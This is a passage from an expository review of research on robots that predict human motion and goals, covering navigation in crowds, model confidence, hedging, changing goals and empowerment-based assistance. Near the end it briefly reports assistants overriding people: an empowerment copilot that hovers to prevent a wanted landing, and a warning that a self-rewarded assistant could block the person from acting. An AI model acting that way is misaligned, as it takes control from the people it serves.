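### Why both results can be right

The non-cooperative robot in the dining hall detected people but assumed that none of them would make room, so it tried to do all the avoiding. The blind robot in the small room did no avoiding, so in practice it relied on people to do it all, which is close to the approach Trautman had rejected as too aggressive. A robot can therefore perform badly because it expects too little of people, as in the dining hall, while one that leaves all the avoiding to them can still reach many goals.

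The versions in the 2026 experiment that could detect people also had trouble when people didn't yield. At Michigan, the robot sometimes got stuck near a table while people ignored it and reached around it for their blocks. This resembles freezing, even though only two people were in the room.

Crowd density is the clearest difference between the settings. Two people in a 3.5-metre square make about 0.16 people per square metre. In the dining hall, the non-cooperative planner became unsafe on more than half of its runs only at densities of about 0.3 and above. In the 2026 experiment, someone avoiding the robot usually had space to step into, which they might not have had in a lunchtime crowd. The tables and the edges of the room, which density doesn't measure, also restricted where people and the robot could go.

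Speed doesn't explain the difference, because both robots had a limit of 0.3 metres per second. At that speed, a robot moves 15 centimetres in the half second someone might take to step aside, so we can't assume either result holds for a fast delivery robot.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Trautman counted runs in which he had to stop the robot. Stratton and colleagues measured goals reached, the directness and smoothness of movement, and people's opinions. They don't report how often the robot touched anyone, how close it came or how often someone had to intervene. The blind robot may have touched nobody or regularly brushed past people, so readers can't compare its higher output with that of the other versions at the same level of risk.

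The team score also favoured a productive robot. It averaged the two people's mean rate of reaching goals with the robot's rate, so the robot counted as much as both people together. If a new version of the robot reached 0.02 more goals per second and each person reached 0.01 fewer, their combined rate would stay the same, but the team score would rise by 0.005. The robot's goals were only visits to tables, while the people's goals produced the towers.

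### Measuring who does the avoiding

Stratton and colleagues calculated a responsibility score for the people and the robot. When two of them are on course to collide, the score measures how much each one's change of movement helps prevent the collision. The score is positive if a person or robot is moving to avoid the collision, negative if they are making it more direct, and zero if they are doing nothing about it or no collision is coming.

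| Site | Robot's responsibility toward people | People's responsibility toward the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan (smaller robot) | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse (larger robot) | 0.18 | 0.02 |

People took less responsibility than the robot at both sites, and at Michigan they were slightly uncooperative on average. This probably hurt CoHAN, which assumes that people and the robot share responsibility equally. At Toulouse, CoHAN's predictions were almost as accurate as those of the constant-velocity version, but at Michigan they were less accurate than assuming that people would stand still.

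The researchers suspect that people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, though the two sites also differed in culture and in the participants' ages. Trautman had a similar problem while preparing his trial. His robot first carried only a laptop and a camera on a thin arm, and diners hardly noticed it in crowds above 0.3 people per square metre. He enlarged it to roughly the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. A planner that expects cooperation may work on one robot and fail on another because they look different.

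The published responsibility scores combine the different versions of the robot, so they don't show what happened around the blind one. That version couldn't deliberately avoid anybody, so anyone it was about to hit had to move. People may have left most of the avoiding to the versions that reacted, and moved out of the way themselves only when they had to. Scoring each version separately would test this explanation.

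An average responsibility score can also hide a few serious conflicts, because it includes the zeros from many uneventful moments. A tester could instead select the moments when a collision was less than, say, two seconds away and report who turned or slowed down first.

Another method is to measure how people move with and without the robot. Day and Karamouzas (2024), in *A Study in Zucker*, did this with six people and a robot 42 centimetres tall in a lobby 6 metres square. One version of the robot drove straight to its goal at a constant speed and ignored people. Two others anticipated collisions and steered to avoid them. The researchers compared people's speed, travel time, deviation from a straight path and the share of time when no collision was imminent.

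The three versions did not differ significantly on any measure, but with only six participants, this is weak evidence that they were equally good. When people and the robot started on opposite sides and had to pass, every version made people's movement less efficient than it was in an empty lobby. There were no collisions, but there were several near misses.

Day and Karamouzas suggest that people quickly realised the straight-driving robot wouldn't react and adjusted their paths early, while an anticipating robot could leave them unsure what it would do. This agrees with the comment in the 2026 experiment that the blind robot seemed more predictable. Day and Karamouzas also found that people were more willing to head toward an imminent collision with the small robot than pedestrians in crowd recordings were with each other. They warn that this may not apply to large or fast robots.

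Stratton and colleagues could have added a similar baseline to their experiment. Participants did a practice trial with the robot parked in the middle of the room. A sixth trial like this, placed at random among the other five, would have let them estimate how much each moving version slowed people down.

### How simulated people can hide the burden

Simulated crowds, such as the social-force pedestrians described earlier, can make a robot look better than it is if it relies on others to avoid collisions. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) instead tested planners on a recording of a busy walkway. They removed one pedestrian at a time and had the robot make the same trip, so at least one path through the crowd always existed and they could compare the robot's trip with the missing pedestrian's. The table gives results for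 181 trips of about 10 metres.

| Planner | Average closest distance to a pedestrian | Trips with a distance under 0.21 m | Average path length | Paths over 25% longer than the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The removed person | 1.1 m | 0% | 8.7 m | – |
| Cooperative planner | 0.9 m | 5% | 8.9 m | 1% |
| Learned planner (SARL) | 0.4 m | 17% | 8.3 m | 1% |
| Dynamic window | 0.6 m | 24% | 12.1 m | 48% |

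The threshold of 0.21 metres is the closest any two people came to each other in the recording. SARL, a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation, took the shortest paths, even shorter than people's. It had caused no collisions in its developers' simulated tests, but it came closer to people than the threshold on 17% of these trips. Trautman and Patel think this happened because the simulated people were too willing to get out of the way.

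The recorded people couldn't react to the robot, so SARL would probably hit real pedestrians on fewer than 17% of trips. But on each trip with a collision, a real person would probably have had to avoid the robot. A test that reported only path length would not have measured that effort and would have ranked SARL first for its short paths.

The widely used dynamic window planner, which continually updates a robot's speed and direction, was inefficient because it froze or took long evasive paths. It also came too close to people more often than SARL did. Avoiding one person in a crowd can bring a robot closer to another, so a planner that freezes or takes evasive paths isn't necessarily safe.

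Changing the simulated crowd used for training could change a robot's failure from taking long detours to passing too close to people. When Trautman and Patel trained the navigation algorithm SARL in a crowded simulated corridor, 71% of its paths were more than 25% longer than a person's. After training in a sparse corridor, it came within 0.21 metres of a person on 21% of trips.

### Separating motion from goals

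Neither the dining hall trial nor the 2026 experiment measures how much worse a robot performs when it doesn't know a person's goal. The 2026 experiment tested motion prediction, and no version of the robot was told which table each person would visit next. Its results give reason not to assume that a more accurate path forecast will improve a robot's work, but they don't show that knowing people's goals is useless.

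An oracle would have been fairly easy to add, because participants had to build their towers in a set order and each person's next table was largely predictable. If a robot had been told that someone was about to need the table in front of it, it could have left before they arrived. A 4.8-second forecast might not show that the person would need that table while they were still picking up a block across the room.

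In the dining hall trial, the planner with the worst safety record considered several goals for each person. It assumed that people would never make room for the robot, so knowing where they might be heading helped little. Among the cooperative planners, considering several goals instead of one reduced unsafe runs from 28% to 19%, or from about 42% to 32% when compared over the same mix of crowds. The improvement was inconsistent across levels of crowding, and some levels had only a handful of runs, so its true size is uncertain. Trautman describes the gain in efficiency as modest.

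The trial had no non-cooperative planner limited to a single goal per person, so it can't show how much goals help a robot that expects no cooperation. It's also unclear whether the planner with one goal per person ignored people's goals. A better experiment would combine two settings for cooperation (the robot expects people to make room, or it doesn't) with three for goals (the robot ignores them, infers them or receives them from the experimenter). It would run all six robots in sparse and dense crowds and record their speed, their contacts with people and the time people lose. The results would show whether knowing a person's goal still helps once the robot realistically predicts who will step aside.

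## When the robot is wrong about the goal

A robot that infers a person's goal can be wrong because it picks the wrong goal from its list, because the real goal isn't on the list, or because the person changes goals midway. At the bins, the arm may predict that the worker will reach into bin 3 when they want bin 4. The worker may be reaching for a dropped screw, which isn't on the arm's list. Or the worker may start toward bin 3, find it empty, and turn to bin 5.

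When the robot picks the wrong goal from its list, more observation usually corrects the mistake, because the hand's path fits the true goal better as the reach goes on. More observation can't help if the true goal isn't on the list, because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1. If the screw is missing from the list, the bin nearest it gets most of the probability that the screw should have had. When the goal changes, more observation helps slowly, because the new evidence first has to outweigh what the robot observed before the change.

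### Why a confident wrong estimate can be worse than none

Suppose the arm needs a part from bin 4. Going there at once saves 2 seconds if the worker wants a different bin, but loses 12 seconds and causes a close approach if the worker also wants bin 4. On average, going at once saves time only if the chance that the worker wants bin 4 is below 1 in 7, or about 14%.

Suppose a worker is reaching for bin 4, one of six bins, and a robot arm also needs something from it. A goal-blind arm that treats the bins as equally likely gives bin 4 a 17% chance of being the worker's target, so it fetches something else first. An arm that wrongly gives bin 3 a 97% chance gives bin 4 less than 1%, so it goes to bin 4 and runs into the worker's hand.

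The same thing can happen over many trips. In the earlier example with a short path and a long path, an arm whose guesses are right only 20% of the time averages 6.44 seconds per trip with a risk of 0.24. An arm that ignores the worker and always takes the long path averages 6 seconds with no risk.

### Measuring confidence in the model

A robot can limit this damage by estimating how well its model explains the person and making its forecasts less certain when the model fits badly. Fisac and colleagues do this with β, which represents how strongly a person prefers efficient steps. Their robot considers about ten possible values of β and updates the probability of each after every step. They call β "model confidence" because someone who walks around a coffee spill that isn't on the robot's map is behaving sensibly, and the error is in the map.

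A simplified version has two models and a person who can step in four directions, one of which leads to the known goal. The confident model gives that step a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The unconfident model gives all four steps 0.25. If both models start with a probability of 0.5 and the person takes one of the unexpected steps, then:

P(confident model) = (0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.04

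One unexpected step therefore cuts belief in the confident model from 0.5 to 0.04, while a step toward the goal would have raised it only to 0.80. After the unexpected step, the robot would need to observe three expected steps in a row to bring that belief back above 0.5.

The robot's forecast combines both models. After the unexpected step, it gives each of the three directions away from the goal a probability of 0.24. A robot that used only the confident model would still give each of them 0.01. Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any point where the chance of a collision is above 1%, so a robot using only the confident model could still plan to cross the person's path in any of those three directions.

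The robot also has to forget old evidence. If the person had first taken ten expected steps, it would take five unexpected steps to bring the robot's belief in the confident model below 0.5. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the probabilities partway back toward equal before each new observation. For example, if the belief moves a tenth of the way back to 0.5 before each step, it levels off at about 0.98 however long the person behaves as expected, and a single unexpected step then cuts it to 0.36.

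### Telling the three errors apart

A robot can estimate the goal and its confidence together. Suppose goal A is to the north and goal B to the east, and both are equally likely at first. The confident model now has two versions, one for each goal, and the unconfident model is the same for both. After one step, the probabilities are:

| Person's step | Confident, goal A | Confident, goal B | Unconfident |
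|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| South | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

A step east fits B, which is on the list, so the robot favours B and stays fairly confident. A step south fits neither goal on the list, so the robot's confidence drops sharply. The robot can therefore tell whether it has chosen the wrong goal from the list or the right goal is missing from the list.

A changed goal is harder to recognise. If the person takes three steps north and then turns east, a robot that never discounts old evidence has almost ruled out B by the turn. After the second step east it favours the unconfident model, just as it would if the goal were missing, and it needs eight steps east before B becomes the most probable explanation. If it had reset its probabilities at the turn, it would have needed only one step.

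*Confidence* can also affect what a robot learns from people who push or guide it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes someone who wants a robot to carry cups closer to the table, when the robot's model has no term for distance from the table. If the person's push is unlikely under every preference the robot considers, the model must be missing something. The earlier *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) found that a robot that learned less from such pushes learned fewer things the person didn't mean to teach, and still performed well when the pushes concerned something in its model. But this method can't identify what the model is missing.

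### The drone experiment

To test model confidence, Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking in three situations, which gave 48 paths. They replayed each path beside a simulated drone that had to fly across the same room. One version of the drone fixed β at 10 (high confidence), another fixed it at 0.05 (low confidence), and the third adapted it.

| What the drone's model lacked | Smallest distance from the person | Drone's travel time |
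|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| An obstacle, the coffee spill | Adaptive drone stayed farther away | Adaptive drone was faster |
| One of the person's goals | Similar for all three | Adaptive drone was several seconds faster |

With the complete model, the low-confidence drone did about as well as the high-confidence drone. The low-confidence drone was close to goal-blind, because at a β of 0.05 the goal has very little effect on the forecast. Their similar performance suggests that knowing where the person was going helped little in that room.

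When there was a spill, the low-confidence drone came closer to people than the adaptive one, even though low confidence is supposed to make a robot cautious. This may be because a very uncertain forecast spreads the probability thinly. The room was 3.66 metres square, and the drone had to stay out of a square 0.3 metres wide centred on the person. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, any square of that size would contain them only 0.7% of the time. That is below the planner's 1% limit, before allowing for errors in the drone's own flight. A designer who relies on low confidence for safety should therefore check that the robot keeps its distance when its forecast is almost flat.

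Both fixed settings were extreme, so the experiment doesn't show that adapting β is better than choosing a sensible fixed value from calibration data. But the adaptive drone never did noticeably worse than the others, so adapting seems to be a low-risk precaution.

### The optimistic part of the safety certificate

The drone's planner comes with a "probabilistic safety certificate", which combines two calculations. One gives a worst-case limit on how far the drone can stray from its planned path. The other, weaker calculation estimates the chance that the person will be in the way.

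To save time, the planner uses the highest chance of a collision at any single moment as its estimate for the whole path. Suppose the chance is 1% at each of ten moments. The actual chance for the whole path is about 1% if the same few movements by the person would cause a collision at all ten moments, but 10% if a different movement would cause each collision. The planner uses 1% in both cases.

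Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation errs "on the side of optimism", but argue that the drone can correct an underestimated risk by replanning. Replanning helps only if the drone still has time to move away. It plans to fly at no more than 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the person walks at about 1 metre per second, so it may not get away if it recognises the risk late. The 1% limit is therefore better understood as a setting for how cautious the drone is than as a guarantee that it will hit someone on fewer than 1% of flights.

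### Model confidence with several people

Early versions of this method needed so much computation that robots had to move slowly and could account for only one or two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) made it faster by simulating 8,192 possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor. With five values of β and ten goals, a ten-step forecast for one person took 0.008 seconds. The paper reports a 300-fold speedup over a simple program on an ordinary processor, but an optimised program on the same processor took 0.229 seconds, so using the graphics processor made the forecast about 29 times faster.

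How fast a robot calculates affects safety because people keep moving in the meantime. If a person walks at 1.42 metres per second toward a robot moving at 1 metre per second, the gap between them shrinks by 24 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

Lu and colleagues tested their method on a wheeled robot in a room measuring 9.6 by 5.4 metres, where people walked between randomly chosen goals. The robot averaged 0.7 metres per second with five people and 21 possible goals, and reached 1.1 with two people, eight goals and a different planner.

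At first the robot was too cautious around several people, because the forecasts filled most of the free space. This resembles freezing, and it is a natural side effect of accounting for uncertainty. The researchers fixed it by assuming that a person standing still would not suddenly move fast. That makes the robot more efficient, but it is another assumption about people, and it will be wrong when someone standing still hurries off.

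They also reset the robot's estimate of a person's goal and β whenever that person left a goal, which avoids the slow recovery in the example above but doesn't help when someone changes their mind between goals. The robot had some near misses, which the researchers attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour. They don't report the number of near misses or test another robot in the same room, so the trial shows that the method can run fast enough, but not that it is safer than a simpler one.

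### When the person hasn't decided

Low confidence shows that the model fits badly but not why. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) considers tasks in which the person and the robot both know every possible goal. If the person's movement fits none of them, the person most likely hasn't decided. The paper's "proactive" robot then chooses its own goal to steer the person toward one that suits the team. When its confidence is higher, it tries not to change the person's mind.

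In the study, 21 people used their hand to move an avatar and collect diamonds alongside a robot avatar. Each person worked with three robots: the proactive robot, one that ignored the person's goal and always went for the nearest diamond, and one that inferred the person's goal and chose a different one.

| Robot | Diamonds collected | Hesitation before each reach | "I often changed" my goal because of the robot (out of 5) | Ranked first |
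|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-blind | 18.9 | 0.95 s | 3.7 | 19% |
| Infers and avoids | 15.2 | 1.20 s | 1.7 | 33% |
| Proactive | 17.1 | 0.87 s | 2.7 | 47% |

The goal-blind team collected the most, but people said they often had to change their own goals. The robot committed to a diamond immediately, so people could easily tell where it was going and choose another. As with the blind mobile robot among the tower builders, part of the team's success came from people adapting to the robot.

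How well a goal-blind robot performs depends on people's willingness to adapt. Pandya and colleagues also ran simulations with a "stubborn" person who never changed goals. The goal-blind team averaged 3.2 goals, compared with 8.6 for the proactive team. With a simulated person who waited to see what the robot would do, the goal-blind team did better, averaging 7.7 goals to the proactive team's 6.4. A comparison that includes only accommodating people will overstate how well goal-blind robots perform beside someone who is busy or hasn't noticed them.

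The study's safety probability of 99.96% also needs careful reading because it is measured per time step. The researchers report 13 collisions in 37,800 time steps, which made up 84 games of 45 seconds each, so there was about one collision every six or seven games.

### Planning for several goals at once

A robot can hedge by choosing an action that works reasonably well for all the likely human goals, rather than relying on one guess. For each action, the robot calculates how long its task would take under each possible goal, multiplies each duration by that goal's probability, and adds up the results. It takes the action with the lowest total and repeats the calculation as the probabilities change.

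Suppose a robot arm must place one part on each side of a bench, starting with the side the worker isn't using. Moving straight to the correct side takes 4 seconds, and moving to the wrong side first takes 10. Moving forward along the middle until the worker's goal is clear, then going to the correct side, takes 5 seconds in total. If the arm's best guess has a 60% chance of being correct, acting on it takes an average of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 seconds, so starting along the middle is faster. Committing to a side is faster only when that chance is above 83%.

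*Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016) tested hedging with 28 people who tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the boxes. A robot with fixed behavior stamped the boxes in a random order. A second robot waited until it was 50% sure of the person's goal, then committed to a different box and stopped checking the person's goal. A third robot, which hedged, kept updating its estimate of the goal and its movement. The results exclude two people who didn't follow the instructions.

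| Robot | Trials with a collision | Robot's time | Time until both finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12 of 26 | 46.4 s | 58.6 s |
| Predicts once, then acts | 8 of 26 | 56.7 s | 60.6 s |
| Hedging | 0 of 26 | 64.6 s | 65.9 s |

The hedging robot's hand never came within 8 centimetres of the person's, while the robot that predicted once was that close 0.44% of the time. People waited about a second less with the hedging robot than with the fixed one (0.46 seconds against 1.62), but the whole job took 7 seconds longer. The time people took on their own tasks didn't differ significantly.

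Hedging probably prevented some collisions, since a robot that keeps checking can back away when the person turns toward its box. But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from hedging. The hedging robot also moved more slowly, which gave people more time to avoid it, and the fixed robot might have had fewer collisions if it had also taken 64.6 seconds. The robot that predicted once was a weak baseline because it committed when it had as much as a 50% chance of being wrong. A better test would add a robot that acts on its best guess but keeps checking it, and slow all the robots to the same speed.

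People's ratings depended on whether they had a collision, but did not differ significantly between robots. In trials without a collision, all three robots scored between 5.3 and 5.6 out of 7. In trials with one, the fixed robot averaged 4.4 and the robot that predicted once averaged 4.9. A robot may therefore get little credit for often guessing right until a wrong guess causes contact.

Hedging helps only when the person's goal is one the robot considers. If the robot considers only four boxes and the person reaches for a screw between two of them, a plan that suits all four boxes can still put the arm in the person's way.

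### Following a goal that changes

When a person changes goals, the robot has to decide which of their past actions still help it infer what they want. Suppose someone chops vegetables and makes dressing for a salad, then decides to make a stew instead. If the robot forgets all of these actions, it loses the chopped vegetables as a clue to the stew, but if it remembers them all, the dressing will keep misleading it about the goal.

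The method that Ghose and colleagues describe in *I've Changed My Mind* keeps several possible versions of the person's relevant history:

1. The robot stores up to three sets of past actions that could all belong to one recipe.
2. After each new action, it adds that action to every set and checks whether the set still fits a recipe it knows.
3. If none of the sets fits, the robot concludes that the person has changed goals.
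4. It then searches for new sets that include the latest action, keeping actions common to many recipes and dropping the more specialised ones first.
5. It chooses its next action to help with the recipes that remain, while leaving the person actions that will reveal which one they want.

The researchers tested the new method in simulated cooking with 30 recipes, running each of the 870 possible switches from one recipe to another three times. They mainly compared it with a robot that also allowed for changes of goal but relied mostly on recent actions. When the simulated person switched recipes, the new method settled on the correct one earlier and wasted fewer steps. It kept this advantage when 10% of the person's actions were mistakes. When the person never switched, the two methods stopped making wrong guesses at about the same point, so the new method is mainly useful when people change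 their minds.

There is very little evidence from real people. One of the researchers cooked with a physical robot and switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The other method didn't recover until the last step.

The method needs a complete list of recipes. If a person made a dish that isn't on the list, their actions would also fit no recipe, and the robot would mistake this for a change of goal and look for a replacement among the listed dishes. Combining the method with an estimate of model confidence might help, since the robot could stop guessing if no replacement fitted either.

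It also assumes that the person and robot take turns and that neither repeats an action. The robot needed 2 to 5 seconds to choose each step, even on a powerful graphics processor. That may be acceptable in a kitchen, but a worker's hand would have reached the bin and left before the robot had chosen its next step.

### Getting people to reveal their goals

As mentioned earlier, a robot can also reduce wrong guesses by doing the steps that many recipes share and leaving the person the ones that reveal their goal. The cooking robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* chooses its steps by looking several moves ahead. It scores each possible future on whether its own actions would be useful for many recipes, so that they do little harm if its guess is wrong, and on how much the person's next action would reveal.

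For example, if the ingredients on the table could make a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the last shared ingredient. The person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish.

In simulations with 30 recipes, preparing a meal took an average of 18.7 steps if nobody wasted any. The table gives the average number of extra steps.

| How the robot chose its actions | Extra steps |
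|---|---|
| Useful and revealing actions, using the full history | 0.70 |
| Actions expected to give the most information | 7.02 |
| Revealing actions, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Passive inference from the person's actions | 11.0 |

The difference between the first and third rows shows how much the history matters. Without the history, the robot fetched combinations of items that no recipe used, such as a glass and salt. The robot also did worse when the researchers removed either half of its score. With only usefulness in the score, it kept doing general chores after it should have moved on to the dish itself.

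These numbers probably overstate the benefit outside the simulation. The simulated people followed the same bank of recipes the researchers had used to train the robot's goal predictor, so its model of them was almost exactly right. The passive method was designed for people and robots acting at the same time, and Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it to turn-taking. In two demonstrations with a physical robot, the new method took one and three extra steps while the others took between seven and ten, but the person in these demonstrations was one of the researchers.

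The robot also assumes that the person's goal is on its list and never changes. *I've Changed My Mind* tested an earlier version of the approach and found that it often missed changes of goal. Making people reveal their goals early mainly helps the robot choose correctly from the list. It could make a later change harder to notice if early certainty leads the robot to stop looking for one.

### Letting people state their goals

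The simplest remedy is often to let the person say what they want, and people seem to expect robots to need this help. Before the connector study described earlier, Huang and colleagues asked their ten participants about working with robots. The participants trusted robots with simple tasks but were less willing to collaborate with them, apparently because they doubted robots could interpret human intentions.

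A person can correct all three errors by stating their goal, including a missing goal if they can use their own words. But this takes time and attention, so a robot shouldn't ask about everything. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) doesn't need a fixed list of goals, and it asks only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption. Suppose a question takes 1.5 seconds and a wrong guess wastes 5 seconds. Asking then saves time on average if the robot's guess has more than a 30% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess could also injure someone, the robot should ask even when an error is much less likely.

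In *Inference VS. Explicitness. Do We Really Need the Perfect Predictor?*, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu (2023) compared stating a goal with inferring it. Eighteen people each carried an aluminium bar with a robot through a course that had at least eight routes. In one run, the robot predicted how the person would push over the next second and used this to infer which way they wanted to go. In another, people pressed buttons on the handle for left, right or straight ahead. The first run had neither system.

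People rated trust, comfort and the robot's contribution higher with either system than in everyone's first run, which used neither. The improvements were similar for the two systems, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. People considered the buttons safer and easier to use, and the predictor more fluid and natural. Completion times did not differ significantly between the two, but with so few people and so many possible routes, the study could have missed a useful difference.

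People pushed with an average force of 5.15 newtons when they had the buttons and 8.00 with the predictor. This difference may not mean that the buttons reduced effort. *When the Inference Meets the Explicitness*, a follow-up by Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu released in February 2026, suggests that people push less while they look down to find the right button, and may push harder with a predictor to make their intentions clear to it.

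The follow-up had 75 volunteers, who made 255 runs in three rounds:

- In the first round, 22 people compared the original predictor with one whose error in forecasting the path one second ahead was 30.6% smaller. Their overall preferences were tied.
- In the second round, 23 people compared the buttons with spoken commands. The speech system misheard about 5% of commands and could take up to a second to respond, but 87% of people preferred it.
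- In the third round, 30 people tried the better predictor, spoken commands, and both together. Both together was the choice of 87%.

None of the systems significantly reduced the force people used compared with having no system, and in the third round the predictor increased it. A predictor is useful alongside speech for other reasons. In one run, a congested wireless network delayed the robot's movements, and the predictor's one-second forecast made up for the delay. A predictor also still works when someone can't speak or press a button.

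Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu conclude that a predictor only has to be good enough, because people stop noticing improvements. That is reasonable for comfort, but it doesn't follow for safety. The better predictor reduced the average error from 19.9 to 13.8 centimetres. A person carrying a bar might not notice that 6-centimetre difference, but it could determine whether a fast arm touches someone's hand.

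Robots can also misunderstand what people say. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who says "It's dark in here", which could be a request to turn on a lamp or to open the curtains. In their experiment, 32 people gave instructions to robots. The robots either confirmed their understanding aloud or simply acted, and they interpreted the instruction either correctly or incorrectly.

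People found it easiest when the robot acted correctly without saying anything. When it silently did the wrong thing, they had to notice the mistake and correct it themselves. In tasks where an error would have serious consequences, people valued spoken confirmation even though it took more effort. An arm about to fetch a screwdriver can therefore reasonably act on its best guess, while one about to lower a blade near someone's hand should say what it is going to do and give the person time to object.

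## Helping a person without knowing what they want

A robot that only shares a bench with a worker can ignore what the worker wants, provided it stays out of the way. But a robot that acts on someone's behalf may efficiently do the wrong task if it does not know what they want. For example, if a person steering a wheelchair-mounted arm wants the cup behind the bottle, an arm that quickly fetches the bottle makes more work for them.

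Researchers often model this situation as an assistance game. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The unknown part, θ, might be the meal the person wants or the house they are building. The person chooses actions knowing θ, while the assistant has only the current state and the history of both players' actions. Together they try to maximise:

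J = expected sum over all steps t of γ^(t−1) × R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ)

R is the shared reward, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. Sharing the reward matters for safety. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own actions, and warned that it could gain by doing the work itself and preventing the person from acting.

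Efficiency here means the effort a person saves, or how often they get what they want. Safety is mostly about control, since an assistant can block the person's goal, override a sensible order or take away someone else's options. Most of the experiments use computer games and simulated grids, so they can't show whether a physical robot would avoid hitting people.

### Giving the person more options

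An assistant can do well without estimating θ if its actions help with most of the things the person might want. One way is to increase the person's empowerment, their ability to influence what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) turned this into a method of assistance in *AvE* and tested it with people.

They define empowerment as a channel capacity, a term from information theory for the most information that a channel can carry. Here the person's next few actions, A, are the message sent, and the state that follows, S, is the message received:

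empowerment = maximum of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H measures uncertainty in bits. H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The person doesn't control this remaining uncertainty. The maximum is over every way the person could choose their actions, so empowerment depends on what they could do rather than what they will do. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment equals log₂ of the number of states they can reach.

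Suppose a person is shut in a room of 4 grid cells, next to an empty room of 12, and has enough moves to reach any connected cell. Their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a robot opens the door between the rooms, the person can reach 16 cells and their empowerment rises to 4 bits. The robot doesn't need to know which cell the person wants to reach. Opening a second door into the same room, or a door too narrow for the person, would add nothing. If the floor carried the person to a random cell whatever they did, their empowerment would be zero, even though they might visit all 16 cells.

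### Blocks, landers and kitchens

Du and colleagues simulated a person walking toward a goal on a grid, with heavy blocks in the way that only an assistant could move. In one set of trials the blocks trapped the person in a corner, and in another they surrounded the person in the centre. A trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

| Assistant | Corner: success, average steps | Centre: success, average steps |
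|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, two candidates including the true one | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers the goal, true goal not on the list | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.30 |
| Infers the goal, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |
| Oracle | 100%, 4.10 | 100%, 1.91 |

The averages leave out failed trials, which makes the unreliable assistants look fast. The empowerment assistant and the oracle both succeeded every time, so the difference between their averages estimates the steps saved by giving the assistant the goal: 1.14 in the corner and 2.89 in the centre. Inferring the goal from a short, correct list saved a little over three-quarters as many steps in both places.

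When inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck. A real person would probably have complained. The trials also favoured empowerment because the person began trapped, and clearing a path for a trapped person helps with almost any goal.

In the test with people, 20 participants played *Lunar Lander*, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing site, with a software copilot that could change their commands. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues instead simulated 10 random continuations from the current state and measured how much the final positions varied. Participants landed successfully in 33% of rounds with a copilot trained to increase this variation, and in 17% with a copilot trained without that objective.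 The empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer.

Although neither copilot could observe the landing site, both could have learned to infer it from the player's last 20 commands, because their training rewarded landing there. The result is therefore good evidence that empowerment helps when added to other training, but weaker evidence that it can replace goal inference.

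When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft in the air can reach more places than one that has landed, so the copilot preserved the player's options by preventing the landing they wanted. A household robot could make the same mistake and stop someone from sealing a parcel.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a variant called effective empowerment. It measures how much the person's actions affect the future given how they actually behave, instead of taking the maximum over everything they could do. They prove that, over a long enough horizon:

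√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ e) × average reward

As before, β measures how strongly the person favours better actions, and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. But the proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states, so the average includes many goals that hardly anyone has. The guarantee does not cover a person whose goal reduces their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child.

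They tested the method in *Overcooked*, a cooking game, with a simulated cook that imitated human play. The table gives the average reward.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

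Effective empowerment beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. It also beat reward inference, but reward inference did about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third. An assistant that understood the cook's aims would surely have beaten random actions, so this experiment doesn't show that empowerment is better than competent inference.

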